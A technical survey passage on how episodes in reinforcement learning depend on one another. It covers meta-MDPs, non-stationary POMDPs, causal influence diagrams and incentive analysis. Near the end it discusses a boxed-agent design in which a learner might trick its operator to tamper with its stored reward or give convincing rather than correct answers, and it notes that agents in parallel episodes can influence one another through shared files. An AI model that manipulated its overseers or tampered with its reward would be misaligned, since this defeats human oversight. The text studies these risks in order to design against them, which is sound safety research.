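*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who doesn't know how slippery the track is. The best plan includes braking a few times to test the surface, although this slows the first episode.

Zintgraf and colleagues compare ways of exploring a small grid with a hidden goal over six episodes of 15 steps each. An optimal Bayesian agent searches the possible locations systematically, and from the second episode on it performs as well as an agent that knew the goal's location from the start. Posterior sampling repeatedly guesses a location and takes the shortest route there. It revisits many squares and needs six episodes to reach the same level. A neural network they trained to approximate the Bayesian agent reached that level by the third episode.

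Beliefs can also carry over from task to task. In *Model-based Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Exploration*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) consider a series of tasks whose hidden parameters are drawn independently from one distribution. Their agent maintains a belief about the whole family of tasks and starts each new task from it. They show that the agent needs less data on a new task if this belief is closer to the truth. The tasks don't influence one another, so all the causal dependence between them is learner-carried.

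### Episodes as options

An older theory also treats a long stretch of behaviour as one action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an *option* by the states in which it can start, a policy, and a probability β(s) of stopping in each state s. For example, opening a door can be an option that starts near a door and stops once the door is open. Choosing among a fixed set of options turns an MDP into a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which actions can take different amounts of time.

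Sutton and colleagues place options inside episodes, so the end of an episode also ends the current option. But if we look at the whole run, each episode can itself be an option that starts at one boundary and stops at the next. White shows that an option's stopping rule corresponds to the discount

γ(s, a, s′) = 1 − β(s′)

If the option is certain to stop in s′, the discount is 0 and there is an objective boundary. The next option starts in the state where the last one stopped. Stopping an option after a fixed time again requires a clock, which Sutton and colleagues provide by letting the stopping rule depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

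Unlike the meta-MDP with a constant Γ, a semi-Markov process takes account of how long each episode lasts. After an option of k steps, it multiplies later rewards by γᵏ. Consider again a policy A that earns 10 in 10 steps and a policy B that earns 12 in 20 steps, and suppose that both earn their reward evenly and every episode starts afresh:

| Discount | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
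| Γ = 0.9 per episode | 100 | 120 |
| γ = 0.99 per step | 100 | 60 |

Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can improve its performance by interrupting an option when a better one becomes available. An agent in a meta-MDP whose actions are whole policies can't do this, because it must follow the policy it chose until the next episode boundary.

### The cost of a meta-MDP

Writing down a meta-MDP is much easier than solving it. If the learner is a neural network with a million parameters, the meta-state contains at least a million numbers, plus any stored data and the state of the house. A meta-MDP also requires the agent to observe all of this, but some of the carry-over state is often hidden.

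Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, analyse a simplified version of Lu and colleagues' method in which each player's policy comes from a table with one number for each combination of state and action. The amount of data required by the paper's guarantee grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and players. To see why, take a game with 5 states and 2 actions, where each table has 10 entries. If each entry can take 10 values, there are 10¹⁰ possible tables for one player and 10²⁰ meta-states for two. Fung and colleagues also observed exponential growth in experiments with a simple coin-matching game.

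Beliefs raise a similar problem because the number of combinations of state and belief in a Bayes-adaptive MDP grows exponentially with the planning horizon (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Exact solutions are therefore feasible only for very small tasks.

A run also supplies little episode-level data. A million steps divided into episodes of 1,000 steps give only 1,000 meta-steps. If a meta-episode is a whole lifetime, the run contains only one meta-episode. The pole-balancing experiment by Garcia and Thomas used 500 lifetimes of 1,000 episodes, or half a million episodes, on each task. Garcia and Thomas could also update the advisor during a lifetime, which took less computation but gave more variable results.

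Zheng and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because a lifetime can involve thousands of policy updates and they could not trace the effects of the artificial reward through all of them. They traced the effects through a limited number of updates and used a learned estimate of the return for the rest of the lifetime. This estimate bootstraps across episodes, so the objective still includes rewards that come after the tracing stops.

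Beck and colleagues conclude that meta-training makes most sense when agents often have to adapt to something new. Their example is a robot chef that trains in many kitchens so it can learn the layout of the next one quickly. The robot will work in only one customer's kitchen, so the other lifetimes have to come from simulators or training kitchens, and the strategy it learns there may fail if the customer's kitchen is too different from them.

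## POMDPs over sequences of episodes

A robot usually has no sensor for the wear on its motors. Its cameras may show the same room and the same task at the start of every episode, yet the same behaviour earns less reward as the motors wear out. A meta-MDP for this robot would need to include this wear in its meta-state, but the robot can't observe it, so the whole sequence of episodes is a POMDP. The robot has to infer the wear from the results of earlier episodes.

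This is easy in the carry-over game because the four possible rewards are all different. A reward of 0 or −1 means the agent has just cooperated, and a reward of 1/2 or −1/2 means it has just defected. An agent that remembers its last reward therefore knows the state of the next episode, even though it observes nothing else.

Returns in larger environments are noisier, and old returns can become misleading. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents whose parameters stay fixed after training and that adapt only through a record of past interaction in their input. A longer record usually provides more evidence about a task that stays the same, but if the task changes, part of the record is out of date and the agent has to work out which part. Old evidence can also become useful again when earlier conditions recur. Run and Ding argue that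 a good average return doesn't show that an agent can handle these changes, and that tests should also measure how well it recovers after one.

### A separate POMDP for each episode

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) models a run as a sequence of POMDPs. Episode i takes place in the POMDP M_i. The POMDPs share the same sets of states, actions and observations, but each has its own start-state distribution, transition probabilities, rewards and observation probabilities. One function, T, links each episode to the next. T(m, h, m′) is the probability that the next POMDP is m′ if the current one is m and the episode has the history h of observations, actions and rewards. For the cleaning robot, m describes the house on Monday morning, h is Monday's work, and m′ describes the house on Tuesday morning.

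A policy π has an expected return J_i(π) in episode i. In an ordinary episodic task, this return is the same for every i, but here it can change between episodes even if the policy is fixed.

Chandak and colleagues call the change between episodes *passive* if only outside factors cause it, *active* if the agent's past behaviour causes it, and *hybrid* if both do. They built a simulation of each kind:

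| Change | Role of the history h in T(m, h, m′) | Simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | None: T is the same for every h | A diabetes patient whose body alternates between two known configurations |
| Active | The agent's behaviour causes the change | A car that loses power in proportion to its average speed in the last episode |
| Hybrid | The agent's behaviour contributes, but conditions also change without it | Air ambulances that get slower the more they fly, while the rate of urgent calls rises and falls |

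A history also includes events that the agent witnessed but did not cause, such as a storm that left mud on the floor. If T depends on h only through such events, the agent has no influence on the next episode, and the change is still passive. Change is active only if the agent's choice of actions can affect M_(i+1).

This notation covers both true resets, where T depends on neither m nor h, and the carry-over game, where T depends only on h.

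### The walking and running robot

Chandak and colleagues illustrate active change with a robot that performs one task a day, either walking or running. Walking earns 8. Running finishes the task sooner and earns 10, but it wears the motors, which reduces the next day's return for both walking and running by a small factor. They don't specify the factor, so suppose each run cuts all later returns by 5%.

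A robot that runs every day then earns 10, 9.5, 9.03, 8.57, 8.15 and 7.74 on the first six days. On the sixth day it earns less than a robot that has only ever walked, but its total stays ahead until day 11:

| Total after | Always walk | Always run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 40 | 45.2 |
| 10 days | 80 | 80.3 |
| 11 days | 88 | 86.2 |
| 30 days | 240 | 157.1 |

The robot can detect the wear only through its returns. If it knows that a first run earns 10, it can infer from a return of 8.57 that it has run three times before. Averaging its past returns would overestimate the next one. After ten days of running, the average is 8.0, but the next run earns 6.0.

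On any given day, running earns 25% more than walking, however worn the motors are. This is a problem for methods that assume passive change. One of them is Prognosticator, which Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*. It estimates how well a policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates, and adjusts the policy to improve the forecast. If the curve is a straight line through three episodes, for example, the forecast for the fourth is

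−2/3 × first return + 1/3 × second return + 4/3 × third return

Because of the negative weight, the method can select a policy that is improving over one that did better in the past. According to the paper, the method is only for cases where past actions don't affect the change.

Suppose that the robot has run for five days and uses a forecast of this kind, with a curve that fits perfectly. Walking and running would both have earned 5% less each day, so the forecast extends both declines. The totals for the next 11 days are:

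| From day 6 on | Forecast assuming passive change | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Switch to walking | 53.4 | 68.1 |

The forecast for walking is too low because walking would stop the decline. But the forecast for running is exactly right, so a robot that runs never gets a result that contradicts the assumption. It keeps running and makes the damage worse.

The best plan depends on how many days remain. With new motors, running today earns 2 more than walking but reduces everything the robot earns later by 5%. Running is worthwhile only if those later earnings would otherwise total less than 40. The robot should therefore walk until five days remain and run on those five, which earns 245.2 over 30 days. With an unlimited number of days and a discount Γ between episodes, walking is better whenever Γ is above 5/6. At Γ = 0, the robot should run every day.

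### The whole run as a single POMDP

Chandak and colleagues point out that one could instead treat the sequence as a single long episode in a "mega" POMDP that contains all the smaller ones. Its hidden state is the ordinary state, the current m, and whatever part of the day's history will affect the next m, such as whether the robot has run. The rules of this larger process never change, because the wear is part of the state. The expected total over the next ten episodes is an expected future return.

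In this version, the boundaries between episodes can remain as boundaries in the objective. The 2020 paper on Prognosticator mentions a single endless episode as an alternative and suggests using White's discounting to specify the tasks within it.

Chandak and colleagues still divide the run into episodes, because methods for continuing tasks generally require that the agent can always return to earlier states. Resets ensure this in Huang's repeated tasks. But a health service can't return to an earlier decade to try a different treatment, and the robot can't restore its motors by walking.

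Whether the robot runs once a year or every day, its returns eventually shrink to almost nothing. The long-run average reward is therefore 0 for both policies and can't distinguish them, although running once a year earns far more reward for decades. Existing methods for evaluating a new policy in a continuing task also require that the agent observe the true state and that the data come from a steady state, and neither condition holds for the robot.

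### When past performance predicts future performance

Dividing the run provides many episodes to compare, but the comparison helps only if the change follows a pattern. Chandak and colleagues assume that the way performance changes is itself fixed. Let π be the policy we want to evaluate and π′ the policy that the agent actually follows in episode i. They assume that

Pr(J_(i+1)(π) | M_i; π′) = Pr(J_(i+1)(π) | J_i(π); π′)

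π's present performance must provide as much information about its next performance as the hidden POMDP would, and the relationship between the two performances must stay the same from episode to episode. The robot satisfies both requirements. If running would earn x today, it would earn 0.95x tomorrow if the robot runs today and x if it walks, whatever the date.

The assumption fails for a motor that deteriorates without any effect on performance until the day it breaks. The returns before the breakdown are all the same, so they can't be used to predict it. But past returns can still be enough to predict sudden changes if performance jumps between a few levels in a regular pattern.

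Sometimes the latest return isn't enough but the latest two are. Suppose that performance follows the sine of the episode number. The same value occurs once on the way up and once on the way down, so it doesn't determine what comes next. But two successive values do, since

sin(i + 1) = 2·cos(1)·sin(i) − sin(i − 1)

Chandak and colleagues therefore also allow the prediction to use several past returns.

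They give two reasons for making an assumption about performance rather than about the hidden variable itself, such as the friction in a motor. An agent often can't determine the hidden variable from its observations, and even if it could, it would still need to know how the variable affects each policy's return. An assumption about performance replaces both steps.

### Evaluating a policy that the agent has not followed

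Chandak and colleagues used this assumption to develop OPEN, a method that uses data from one policy to predict the future returns of another. Suppose the robot walked on 80% of days while collecting data, and we want to know what would happen if it ran on 80% of days instead.

The first step is to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past episode. A standard technique, *importance sampling*, multiplies each return by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. A running day gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a walking day a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. With new motors, the estimate is 40 after a run and 2 after a walk. The average is

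0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6

which is the correct expected return for the new policy, although every single estimate is far off.

These estimates still describe motors that wore out under the old policy. That policy ran on one day in five, so returns fell by an average of 1% a day. OPEN corrects for this by applying the day's weight a second time, to the result of the following day. A run leaves 95% of the next day's return and a walk leaves all of it, so the corrected rate is

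0.2 × 4 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.96

or a fall of 4% a day. Under passive change this second correction would make no difference on average, because the next day's conditions wouldn't depend on the day's actions.

The method must then learn the rate of change from very noisy estimates. An ordinary regression of each estimate on the previous one would be biased towards zero, even with unlimited data, because its inputs contain errors. OPEN instead replaces each input with a prediction from earlier estimates, whose errors are unrelated to that input's error. Chandak and colleagues prove that the estimated rate converges to the true one if the relationships are linear and successive estimates are correlated. Their proof covers predictions from a single past episode, while their experiments use several hundred.

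If the agent continues with the policy that produced the data, all the weights are 1 and neither correction changes the forecast. Whether the change is active or passive therefore matters only for predicting the effect of a different policy, as with the robot that considers switching to walking.

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot and on the simulations of diabetes, the car and the air ambulances. In each trial, they collected 2,000 episodes with one policy and predicted the return of another over the next 200 episodes. They compared the predictions with the average return across 30 simulated futures. They ran 30 trials for every method and rate of change.

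In one trial with the robot, the data came mostly from walking, while the new policy mostly ran. OPEN correctly predicted that returns would fall faster after episode 2,000 than before. Across the tests with active or hybrid change, it was generally more accurate than a version of Prognosticator, which in turn was more accurate than a method that ignored change. OPEN also beat Prognosticator on the diabetes task, where the change was passive, which the researchers attribute to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the type of curve it fits. When nothing changed, the method that ignored change did best overall.

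OPEN's predictions sometimes varied widely when the environment changed fast. OPEN also gives a single number with no margin of error, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it unmodified in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible. They tested only prediction and left for future work the problem of choosing a policy that accounts for the damage it causes.

### Hidden variables that the agent cannot influence

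Other models also let a hidden variable differ between episodes but give the agent no control over it. The oldest discussed here is the *hidden-parameter MDP* from *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013). The environment draws the hidden parameters from a fixed distribution p(z) at the start of each task, and they stay the same until the next task. In one example, an agent swings bats of different lengths and weights. It knows when it has a new bat but not what kind of bat it is.

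Once the parameters are known, each task is an ordinary MDP. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris describe the model as a type of POMDP whose hidden state "has no dynamics", which makes the parameters easier to infer. In their version, the parameters affect only how the environment responds to actions, while *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (2020) lets them affect the rewards as well.

Earlier tasks can't affect the next draw, but they can teach the agent what bats are like in general. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested this with a cart and a hinged pole. They trained a model on seven combinations of pole mass and length, then gave it 50 data points from each new pole. Its error in predicting changes in the pole's angular speed was about a sixth that of a model that treated all the data as coming from a single pole, and about a fifteenth that of a model that used only the 50 new points. Fu and colleagues'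 lifelong learner, described earlier, uses the same kind of task sequence.

In many settings, the next value of the hidden variable depends on the last one. A windy day, for example, is more likely after another windy day. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, model this with a *dynamic-parameter MDP*. The hidden variable z stays fixed during an episode and then changes according to p(z′ | z). The change is passive, since it does not depend on the agent's actions. If the agent could see z, adding it to the ordinary state would give a fully observable MDP.

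The LILAC method learns to infer z from a completed episode, predict the next z, and choose actions that suit the prediction. In one test, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target it can't see. After each episode, the target moves 0.5 radians around a circle of radius 0.1. An arm that always reaches for the centre misses by 0.1, and one that reaches for the target's previous position misses by about 0.05. An arm that has learned the pattern can reach the new position directly.

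Xie and colleagues found that a standard algorithm learned an averaged behaviour, the first of these strategies. LILAC earned higher and more stable returns than three other algorithms on this task and on tasks with changing wind, loads and other disturbances. It performed about equally well whether the target moved by 0.2 or 0.8 radians per episode, and it matched the standard algorithm when the target was fixed. The experiments used only three random seeds per method.

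LILAC keeps its prediction of z for the whole episode, even if the first few steps suggest that the prediction is wrong. The model also assumes that z never changes within an episode. One of the test environments, a two-dimensional world with food and obstacles, has no resets. Its episodes are the periods between changes in the hidden disturbance.

An agent in either model can still influence what it *knows* about z. Exploring in one episode can reveal the wind or the target's path and so improve the agent's choices in the next, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. This dependence is learner-carried. Knowing the last z can greatly help the agent predict the next one in a dynamic-parameter MDP, but it doesn't help in a hidden-parameter MDP if the agent already knows the distribution of z.

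*Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent more influence. In its model, the context changes over time depending on the history, as when a film service's recommendations change how its users behave. If every possible history could have a different effect, the difficulty of learning would grow exponentially with the length of the history. The paper avoids this in a special case where the context depends only on summary quantities of the history.

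| Model | What determines the next hidden value | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-parameter MDP | A fresh draw from a fixed distribution | No |
| Dynamic-parameter MDP | The last value and chance | No |
| Sequence of POMDPs with T(m, h, m′) | The last POMDP, the episode's history and chance | Yes, if the change is active or hybrid |
| History-dependent contexts | The history so far and chance | Yes |

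The walking and running robot fits neither of the first two models. If we treated motor wear as z and learned p(z′ | z) from a period of daily running, the model would predict another 5% loss every day, including days when the robot walks. This is the same mistake as in the passive forecast.

### Consistency between trajectories

An environment can also change during an episode. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for the two cases. An environment is *stationary* if the same transition rules apply at every step of a trajectory (here, one run from start to finish). It is *consistent* if the same rules apply at corresponding times in different trajectories. Two times can correspond if, for example, they fall in the same block of eight steps.

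Suppose a building switches off half its lights at noon every day. For a robot that works there in daily episodes, the environment is consistent between days but not stationary within each day. The running robot's environment is stationary within each day but not consistent between days, because its motors get worse.

Wang and colleagues tested both properties with a task in which the agent has to predict a sequence of numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the previous few, keeping only the part after the decimal point. They created four versions:

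| | Same weights throughout a trajectory | Weights change every eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| **All trajectories follow the same rule** | Consistent and stationary | Consistent only |
| **The rule depends on the trajectory's first number** | Stationary only | Neither |

For both learning algorithms they tried, a lack of consistency reduced performance more than a lack of stationarity. They suggest this is because the agent has to remember the first number for the rest of the trajectory, so the result may reflect the demands on memory more than the difference between trajectories. Also, the first observation in their environment always identifies the rule, whereas the running robot sees nothing in the morning that reveals the state of its motors.

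The definition of consistency compares trajectories but doesn't account for why they differ. For example, a robot whose motors rust and one whose motors wear out from running can produce the same declining returns, and both environments are inconsistent in the same way. But only the second robot can slow the decline by walking instead of running.

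## Causal graphs linking episodes

Causal graphs are the standard way to represent the difference between a robot whose motors rust and one that wears them out by running.

### Nodes, arrows and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if X directly influences Y. For the robot that wears itself out, one arrow leads from Monday's running to the condition of the motors, and another from the motors to Tuesday's return. These form a *directed path*, a route that follows the arrows forwards. For the rusting robot, the first arrow starts at the damp air instead, so no directed path leads from Monday's running to Tuesday's return.

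*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives each node a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and independent random noise. An *intervention* replaces this function with a fixed value. The node's usual causes then no longer affect it, but all the nodes downstream still respond to the fixed value.

Observing a variable is different from intervening on it. A storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these "seeing" and "doing". The probability of y after seeing x is P(y | x), and the probability of y after making x happen is P(y | do(x)).

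A *causal influence diagram* adds decision nodes and utility nodes to a causal graph. A decision node has no function setting its value until the agent chooses a policy, and the arrows into it come from whatever the agent can observe at that point. Utility nodes are the quantities whose sum the agent should maximize.

### Two episodes of the carry-over game

Two episodes of the carry-over game need six nodes:

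- S₁, the first state, which the environment draws at random.
- A₁, the first choice. It is a decision node with no arrows into it, because the agent observes nothing.
- R₁, the first reward, with arrows from S₁ and A₁.
- S₂, the second state, with an arrow from A₁, whose value it copies.
- A₂, the second choice, again with no arrows into it.
- R₂, the second reward, with arrows from S₂ and A₂.

The only directed path from one episode to the other is A₁ → S₂ → R₂. If we intervene to change A₁ from "defect" to "cooperate", R₁ falls by 1/2 and R₂ rises by 1.

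A reset boundary removes arrows from this graph. If the environment drew S₂ at random, the arrow from A₁ to S₂ would disappear, along with the path that runs through it. An objective boundary leaves every arrow in place but changes which rewards are utility nodes. When the agent chooses A₁ to maximize its per-episode return, R₁ is a utility node and R₂ is just another consequence of A₁.

Graphs of larger environments need more nodes but are read the same way. Chandak and colleagues draw one column per episode and show active change as arrows from the decisions in one column to the next column.

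### Three grades of dependence

Two episodes are *correlated* if knowing what happened in one changes the probabilities for the other. One episode has a *causal effect* on another if intervening on an action in the first changes the return of the second. The agent has an *incentive* to use this effect only if the objective for that action includes the second episode's return.

Episodes that share a policy can be correlated without affecting each other. Suppose that we toss a coin before the run to choose between an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects. The table shows the expected reward in the second episode, depending on whether we merely see the agent's first choice or force it:

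| Version of the game | First choice | R₂ if we see this choice | R₂ if we force this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random state before every episode | Cooperate | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| | Defect | 0 | −1/4 |
| State carries over | Cooperate | 0 | 1/4 |
| | Defect | −1/2 | −3/4 |

When the state is randomized before every episode, the policy is a common cause of the choices in both episodes, and no directed path leads from A₁ to R₂. Observing the first choice reveals which agent is playing and therefore what it will do next, but forcing that choice gives no information about the agent and has no effect on the second episode. Once we know which policy the coin selected, the first episode provides no further information about the second, consistent with Huang's proof that episodes are independent under a fixed policy.

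When the state carries over, both connections are present. Forcing cooperation instead of defection raises the next reward by 1, but the observed difference is only 1/2, because an agent that cooperated the first time also cooperates the next time, which lowers its reward. A correlation can therefore understate a causal effect, as well as appear where there is none.

In the carry-over game with a per-episode return, the action A₁ affects the next state S₂, but the agent has no incentive to control S₂. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it would matter to the agent whether its decision could influence X separately from the decision's other effects. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. To apply this to A₁, we fix a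 policy for A₂, which makes A₂ an ordinary node. The path from A₁ through S₂ leads only to R₂, which isn't a utility node, so the condition isn't met.

The agent still lowers R₂ by defecting. Everitt and colleagues point out that a side effect doesn't count as an incentive, even if every optimal policy has it.

If the objective is R₁ + Γ·R₂, with any Γ above 0, R₂ becomes a utility node and the incentive appears. When Γ is below 1/2, the incentive is too weak to change what the agent does. At Γ = 0.25, for example, the agent would gain 0.25 if it could set S₂ to "cooperated" without lowering R₁, but it still defects. Above 1/2 it cooperates, although the diagram is the same. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strengths of incentives. The method also requires the causal relationships to be known in advance and has difficulty with relationships that change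 over time.

### The path through the learner

So far the policy has been fixed. If the agent learns during the run, the graph needs nodes for its parameters in each episode, θ₁ and θ₂, and for the data D₁ from the first episode. The parameters influence the choices, the choice and its reward go into the data, and the data change the parameters. This creates a second directed path between the episodes:

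A₁ → D₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → R₂

This path runs through the learner, so a perfect reset of the environment doesn't remove it. Suppose the state is random before every episode and the agent cooperates with probability 0.5, but lowers this to 0.4 if it cooperates in the first episode and receives −1. If we force it to defect in the first episode, its expected reward in the second is −0.25. If we force it to cooperate, it receives −1 half the time, and its expected second reward is then −0.2. Otherwise it remains −0.25, so the average is −0.225. Cooperating in the first episode therefore raises the expected second reward by 0.025, entirely through what the agent learned.

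The same path can connect people who don't interact. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, study health trials in which one algorithm chooses treatments for many users and learns from all of them. For example, if the first users of an exercise app ignore its morning reminders, the app may send fewer to everyone else. How far one user walks can then depend on how another responded to the reminders.

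Zhang and colleagues describe each user by what would happen to them under every possible sequence of treatments. They assume these *potential outcomes* are independent between users, so one user's treatment doesn't affect another user whose own treatments stay the same. The recorded histories are still dependent, because the algorithm uses everyone's past to choose everyone's next treatment. They would be independent if policies fixed in advance chose the treatments.

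Ignoring this dependence can make a trial's results look more certain than they are. Zhang and colleagues prove that a standard variance estimate can be too low and derive a corrected one. Their proof holds the number of treatment decisions per user fixed and assumes that the algorithm's policies converge as the number of users grows. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in such trials, still lists developing a powerful and robust method for a large class of learning algorithms as an open challenge.

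### Which paths should count

A path through the parameters exists whenever an algorithm learns from one episode and acts on what it learned in a later one. If "independent episodes" meant that no directed path connected them, no online training run would have independent episodes, and the term couldn't distinguish a game of chess from an uncleaned house. There are at least two weaker definitions:

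| Definition of independence | Chess program that learns from each game | Carry-over game, per-episode return | Carry-over game, lifetime return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No path from one episode to the next | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No path when the later policy is held fixed | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| No path to a later return that counts | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The chess program in the table maximizes its score in each game and plays an opponent that remembers nothing.

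The second definition isolates dependence carried by the environment. To apply it, we intervene on θ₂, which cuts the arrow from the data to the parameters, and on any memory or stored data the agent keeps. A true reset leaves no such dependence, whichever later policy we choose.

If the environment carries something over, the size of the effect can depend on the later policy. When the robot with new motors runs on Monday, it loses 5% of Tuesday's return, which is 0.5 if it runs again on Tuesday and 0.4 if it walks. One could fix the later policy at what it would have been had the agent taken some default action on Monday. This still removes the path through the learner, but uses a policy that could have occurred.

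The drawback of holding the learner's later policy fixed is that this sometimes removes the most important effect. Garcia and Thomas's advisor chooses exploratory actions for another agent, and those actions improve later episodes only through what that agent learns. If the agent's later policy were held fixed, the advisor would contribute to later episodes only through the actions it chooses in them.

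The third definition concerns only incentives. It suits a designer who wants to know what an objective rewards, but it allows the agent to do any amount of damage to later episodes.

Sometimes a designer wants later rewards to count, except when the agent obtains them in a particular way. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose excluding rewards that the agent obtains through its influence on *delicate* state, meaning state that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Their agent evaluates each action as if the delicate state had developed as it would have after a default action, while everything else responds normally. The evaluation assumes some fixed policy for the agent's later steps.

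In the carry-over game with a lifetime return, suppose S₂ is delicate and the default is to defect. The agent then calculates R₂ as if it had defected, whatever it actually does. Cooperating loses 1/2 a unit of reward and appears to bring nothing, so the agent defects, as it would with an objective boundary.

The two methods differ when more than one path links the episodes. A path-specific objective could give the cleaning robot credit on Tuesday for floors that are still clean, but not for having persuaded the owner to accept dirtier ones. An objective boundary at midnight cannot make this distinction.

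Farquhar and colleagues stress that their agent may still change the delicate state by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm. The designer also needs a causal model to simulate these effects, because experiments alone generally can't identify them when they extend over more than one step.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

A news recommender can change who uses it and what they like to read, and so change the data it receives later. Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, which they define as a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. In a causal graph, it requires a directed path from the algorithm's outputs to its later inputs.

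If a crash-prediction system trained in summer encounters snowy roads, its inputs have shifted, but the system didn't cause the shift. If it warns drivers of collisions and they brake in time, it has caused a desirable shift. Krueger and colleagues also discuss a medical dataset in which asthma patients with pneumonia had a lower predicted risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used this prediction to treat them less aggressively would make the prediction wrong.

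Later work on performative prediction also studies what Chandak and colleagues call hybrid change. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) argue that real shifts are rarely caused by the model alone or by outside events alone, and they extend the ideas of stable and optimal models to cases where both contribute.

Krueger and colleagues use four diagrams to compare settings in which a learner might benefit from causing a shift. Two of them concern supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples:

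| Setting | Incentive to cause a shift | If the learner pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Present | Desirable |
| Myopic reinforcement learning | Present | Undesirable |
| Supervised learning with independent examples | Absent | – |
| Supervised learning in which predictions affect later examples | Present | Undesirable |

An ordinary agent should move towards states that bring more reward later, so influencing its future inputs is part of the task. A myopic agent can have the same influence, but its designer wants it to pursue only the present reward. In supervised learning with independent examples, a prediction affects only its own error. In the last setting, which includes the news recommender, there is also a path from predictions to later examples.

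The entry for myopic learning is compatible with the earlier conclusion that the carry-over game with a per-episode return contains no incentive to cooperate. Both fit the same graph but define incentives differently. For Krueger and colleagues, an incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and cooperation does improve average reward over the run. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it weren't there. Everitt and colleagues look only at the utility nodes, and R₂ isn't one of them when the agent chooses A₁.

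The term "hidden" is useful because it draws attention to the learning algorithm as well as the objective. The objective's boundary determines which rewards are supposed to count for an action, but the algorithm may respond to other rewards, as some algorithms did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to design a highly capable agent that has no reason to seek power in the outside world. They rely on the order of events rather than on a reset.

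Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent maximizes the total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first fills in a reward of 0 for every remaining step of the episode. The door then opens and the operator can leave. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it, which locks the door again.

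The main path from one episode to the next is therefore

actions → room → outside world → room in the next episode → next rewards

The operator might leave with a plan for a new medicine or a bad idea the agent suggested, and either could change the world the next episode's operator comes from, so one episode can causally affect another. But no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world and back to the same episode's rewards, because those rewards are final before anything leaves the room.

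Limiting an agent's objective to one episode doesn't by itself remove its incentive to influence the outside world. A cleaning robot with a daily return can influence its owner in the morning and benefit in the afternoon. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the room delays every outside effect until after the episode ends. Inside the room, the agent still benefits from giving the operator answers that are convincing rather than correct.

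The agent also acts on its own model of the world, whose causal graph may differ from the real one. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that believes its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It might then trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the stored number. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, this model predicts everything the agent has seen as well as the correct one does.

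The proposed solution is to penalize models for the memory they use to simulate an episode. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that leaves the outside world frozen until the door opens. If every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true model, a severe enough penalty makes it very likely that the agent eventually stops using dangerous models.

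Much of the argument depends on that assumption. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues offer a comparison of game-playing programs in which those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea but provides little evidence about models of operators and stored rewards. The agent is also far too demanding to build, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves well.

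### Episodes that run in parallel

Many training runs and tests use hundreds of episodes in parallel. If the episodes have separate environments and the parameters stay fixed until all of them finish, no directed path connects one episode to another, although the episodes are correlated for anyone who doesn't know the policy they share. A shared file or website creates directed paths between them.

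When two episodes overlap in time and share a file, arrows can run in both directions between them. One agent writes to the file at step 1, a second reads it and replies at step 2, and the first reads the reply at step 3. The graph still has no loops, because every arrow leads from an earlier step to a later one, but neither episode as a whole comes before the other. Resetting both environments at the start doesn't remove the dependence if both agents can access the file afterwards.

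This also weakens the objective boundary, because an influence that leaves an episode can return before that episode's rewards are final. The sealed room was designed to prevent this. An agent that cares only about its own episode may therefore have an incentive to influence another one, for example to get help with its task.

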